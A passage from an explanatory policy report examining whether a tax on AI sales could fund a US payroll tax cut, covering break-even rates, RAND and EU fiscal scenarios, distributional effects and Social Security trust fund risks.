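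*The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of research by the analysts Exponential View, reports that a 10% price cut raises use by 12 to 18%. Spending then rises by 1 to 6%, so a tax set as a percentage of spending would collect slightly more. The OpenRouter data described earlier show a far weaker response. At that rate, the same price cut would reduce the tax's revenue by more than 9%. A fixed charge per token avoids this risk because its revenue depends only on the number of tokens used.

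The tax also reduces use. If customers respond to it as they respond to other price changes in the Exponential View research, and sellers pass on all of a 20% tax, use falls by 18 to 25% and the government collects $15 to $16 billion instead of $20 billion. Revenue would fall further if customers switched to open-weight models that they ran themselves. Carollo and colleagues find that fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI choose open models so far, but their share is growing quickly on platforms popular with heavy users.

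Payroll taxes are so much larger than AI sales that even small job losses could cancel the revenue from an AI tax. A 20% tax on AI sales that raised $20 billion would bring in 1.1% of what payroll taxes do. If AI reduced taxable wages by 1.1%, the loss in payroll tax revenue would offset the new tax, leaving nothing to finance a payroll tax cut.

The tax rate that makes up for a lost job depends on the price of the AI that replaces it. A worker on $60,000 and the employer owe $9,180 in payroll taxes between them. If the worker finds no other job, the AI tax must collect the same amount:

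break-even tax rate = lost payroll tax / price of the AI.

| Yearly price of the AI that does the job | Break-even tax rate |
|---:|---:|
| $64,590, the full cost of the worker | 14% |
| $32,295, half that cost | 28% |
| $6,459, a tenth of that cost | 142% |

If AI is priced at what the human worker cost, a tax rate near the payroll tax rate is enough to replace the lost payroll tax revenue. If competition lowers the price, customers pay less, but too little revenue is left to tax. None of these rates would pay for a payroll tax cut, because they only replace lost revenue, and they don't account for the income tax the worker paid.

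### RAND's scenarios for federal revenue

Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, examine the same problem across the federal budget. They consider four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI sellers charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They apply these scenarios to an economy in which AI does all the work and to one in which it displaces 10% of the workforce.

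If AI sellers are monopolists, most of the lost wages turn into profit. Price and Suresh estimate that the government would have to roughly double corporate tax rates to tax this profit as heavily as it taxes wages. Doubling today's corporate tax revenue would add only $404 billion, less than a quarter of what payroll taxes raise. If AI sells at cost, there is little profit to tax, and firms that AI undercuts may stop making profits too. Falling prices would shrink tax receipts in dollar terms even if the economy produced as much as before.

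Price and Suresh find that the federal budget would suffer a shock comparable to a recession even if displaced workers later found jobs at similar pay. The loss would be greatest if AI replaced highly paid workers, whose jobs Wenger considers the most exposed. Payroll taxes depend less on these workers than income tax does. A lawyer earning $400,000 and her employer together owe about $36,000 in payroll taxes, while eight clerks earning $50,000 each and their employers owe $61,200. Losing the lawyer's job would therefore reduce income tax revenue more than losing all eight clerks' jobs, but would do less damage to Social Security.

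Other researchers doubt that the tax base is in danger. ITIF argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) that labour's share would have to fall sharply for many years, which it considers unlikely because displaced workers find other work. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) show that the effect depends heavily on the pace of change. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points by 2030. In their extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but GDP growth reaches 15% a year. GDP would have to rise by a third to offset that fall and keep total wages the same, which takes about two years at that rate. Payroll tax revenue could then keep growing while covering a smaller share of the public spending a richer country wants.

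### Europe's budgets under automation

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, find that this is the likely outcome in the European Union, where countries tax labour more heavily than capital. When automation moves income from labour to capital, revenue falls relative to the size of the economy:

lost revenue = (tax rate on labour − tax rate on capital) × fall in labour's share.

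With a 40% tax on labour and a 20% tax on capital, a five-point fall in labour's share of income costs the government 1% of total income. Swapping some of the labour tax for a higher capital tax reduces this loss by narrowing the gap between the rates. If labour starts with 60% of income, a 1.5-point rise in the capital tax could fund a one-point cut in the labour tax, and the same fall in labour's share would then cost 0.875%. This is an argument for the swap even if workers don't gain from it at the start. A tax on AI sales alone would narrow the gap much less than a general tax on capital.

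In the benchmark scenario of Bastani and colleagues, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, and each automated task initially costs 20% less. The economy grows by 12%, but the budget deficit rises by almost 1% of total income if public services grow in line with what people want. Nearly all of the increase in the deficit comes from the smaller tax base. Less than a tenth comes from rising wages throughout the economy, which make labour-intensive services such as teaching and nursing more expensive.

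The deficit rises more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because the gap between the two tax rates differs between countries. If governments instead keep public services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.5% of total income. Alternatively, they can expand services by 7.3% without raising the deficit, but people would want an expansion of 11.3%. In the model, automation therefore does not bankrupt governments, but it leaves money for a payroll tax cut only if services grow more slowly than demand.

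If foreigners supply all the new capital, the deficit rises even when public services do not expand, because income paid abroad escapes consumption tax and sometimes capital tax. A country that imports most of its AI loses revenue in a similar way, and a tax on AI sales within its borders would recover some of it. Bastani and colleagues assume that every displaced worker finds another job, so they may understate the pressure on budgets.

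### Who gains and who loses

At today's AI sales, the effect on any one person would be at most a few dollars a month, so a larger example shows the pattern more clearly. Suppose American AI sales reach $1.1 trillion, and a 10% tax on them funds a one-point cut in the Social Security rate, split equally between workers and employers. Households spend about $22 trillion a year, so if they bear the whole $110 billion, prices rise by an average of 0.5%. At first, employers keep their half of the cut.

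| Person | Yearly spending | Higher costs | Payroll tax cut | Net effect in the first year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Employee earning $60,000 | $45,000 | $225 | $300 | +$75 |
| Employee earning $400,000 | $200,000 | $1,000 | $923 | −$77 |
| Self-employed person earning $60,000 | $45,000 | $425 | $554 | +$129 |
| Pensioner | $30,000 | $150 | $0 | −$150 |
| Person whose job AI has replaced | $30,000 | $150 | $0 | −$150 |

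The employee earning $60,000 would gain more as wages adjusted. If 60 to 80% of the whole cut eventually reached wages, which is the long-run range when the employer and employee halves of the tax are cut equally, the gain would be $135 to $255 a year before income tax.

The high earner loses slightly because the Social Security cut applies only to the first $184,500 of pay. Congress could instead use the same $110 billion to cut the Medicare rate by about 0.8 points, but that would help ordinary workers less. The gain for the employee on $60,000 would shrink to about $15, while the high earner would gain about $600.

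Self-employed people owe both halves of the payroll tax, on 92.35% of their net earnings, so they receive the whole cut immediately. The person in the table also spends $2,000 a year on AI tools for work, and the AI tax adds $200 to that. Someone in the same position who spent more than about $3,300 on AI would lose from the swap unless they could charge their clients more.

Pensioners get much of the money back later because their Social Security benefits rise with prices, not wages, as World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* explains. If the pensioner receives $24,000 a year from Social Security, a 0.5% increase adds $120 and reduces the yearly loss to $30. The same increase in all benefits would cost Social Security about $8 billion a year, or 7% of what the AI tax raises. Private pensions and savings often lack this protection.

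Indexing also matters if AI makes prices fall. American law does not allow the yearly adjustment to reduce benefits, so in RAND's scenario of cheap AI and falling prices, pensions would hold steady while the taxes that fund them shrank. In Europe, indexing could instead help balance the budget. Bastani and colleagues find that if cash benefits rise only with prices or wages, they grow more slowly than the economy, and the savings more than offset the wider deficit in every EU scenario. Those savings would come from people who live on benefits, whose incomes would fall behind everyone else's.

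A person whose job AI has replaced has less protection from higher prices than a pensioner, because most states fix the weekly unemployment benefit when a claim begins. The tax swap helps this person only if cheaper labour leads an employer to hire them. In RAND's scenario of 10% displacement, about 16 million people would lose their jobs. If the $110 billion a year that pays for a one-point payroll tax cut went to them instead, each would get almost $7,000 a year.

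The table assumes that prices rise by 0.5% for everyone, but the burden would depend on how much of each household's budget goes to goods and services that use a lot of AI. Businesses buy most AI, so households would pay the tax mainly through the prices of other things, and their spending on chatbot subscriptions is a poor guide to their share of the burden. If the high earner's purchases used twice as much AI as the average, the swap would cost that person about $1,080 a year instead of $77. If AI mostly cut the cost of basic services such as insurance and customer support, poorer households would bear more of the tax.

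### What happens to Social Security

Social Security's 12.4% payroll tax goes into trust funds that can pay only for its benefits, and Medicare's hospital insurance has its own fund. Cutting the tax rate would not directly reduce anyone's Social Security pension, because the benefit formula uses a worker's earnings rather than the tax paid on them. But the funds would have less money unless Congress replaced the lost revenue.

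In 2011 and 2012, Congress cut the worker's Social Security tax rate from 6.2% to 4.2% and replaced the lost contributions with general revenue. A swap could follow the same model, but Congress would have to choose who bears the risk of a shortfall. Suppose it cuts payroll taxes by $20 billion, but the AI tax raises only $15 billion. If the law gives the trust funds only what the AI tax collects, they are $5 billion short. If the law reimburses them for the full cut, the $5 billion has to come from the rest of the federal budget.

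The trust funds have little room for a shortfall. PDI's discussion paper on AI and job losses puts Social Security's reserves at $2.72 trillion and says they are projected to run out in 2034, or up to 3.8 years earlier if AI displaces many workers. If the reserves fell evenly over eight years, they would shrink by about $340 billion a year. A one-point payroll tax cut with no replacement would add $110 billion a year to that loss, and the reserves would run out about two years sooner. After that, Social Security could pay only what its remaining income covered, so workers might receive a tax cut now and smaller pensions later.

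OpenAI has proposed taxes on automated labour to replace the payroll tax revenue lost when jobs disappear, with payroll tax rates left unchanged. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* describes the company's warning that falling payroll tax revenue would endanger Social Security, Medicaid and food assistance, although general revenue, not payroll tax, funds the last two. The government cannot spend the same dollar on a payroll tax cut, so the more jobs AI eliminates, the more of the money it would need for existing pensions.
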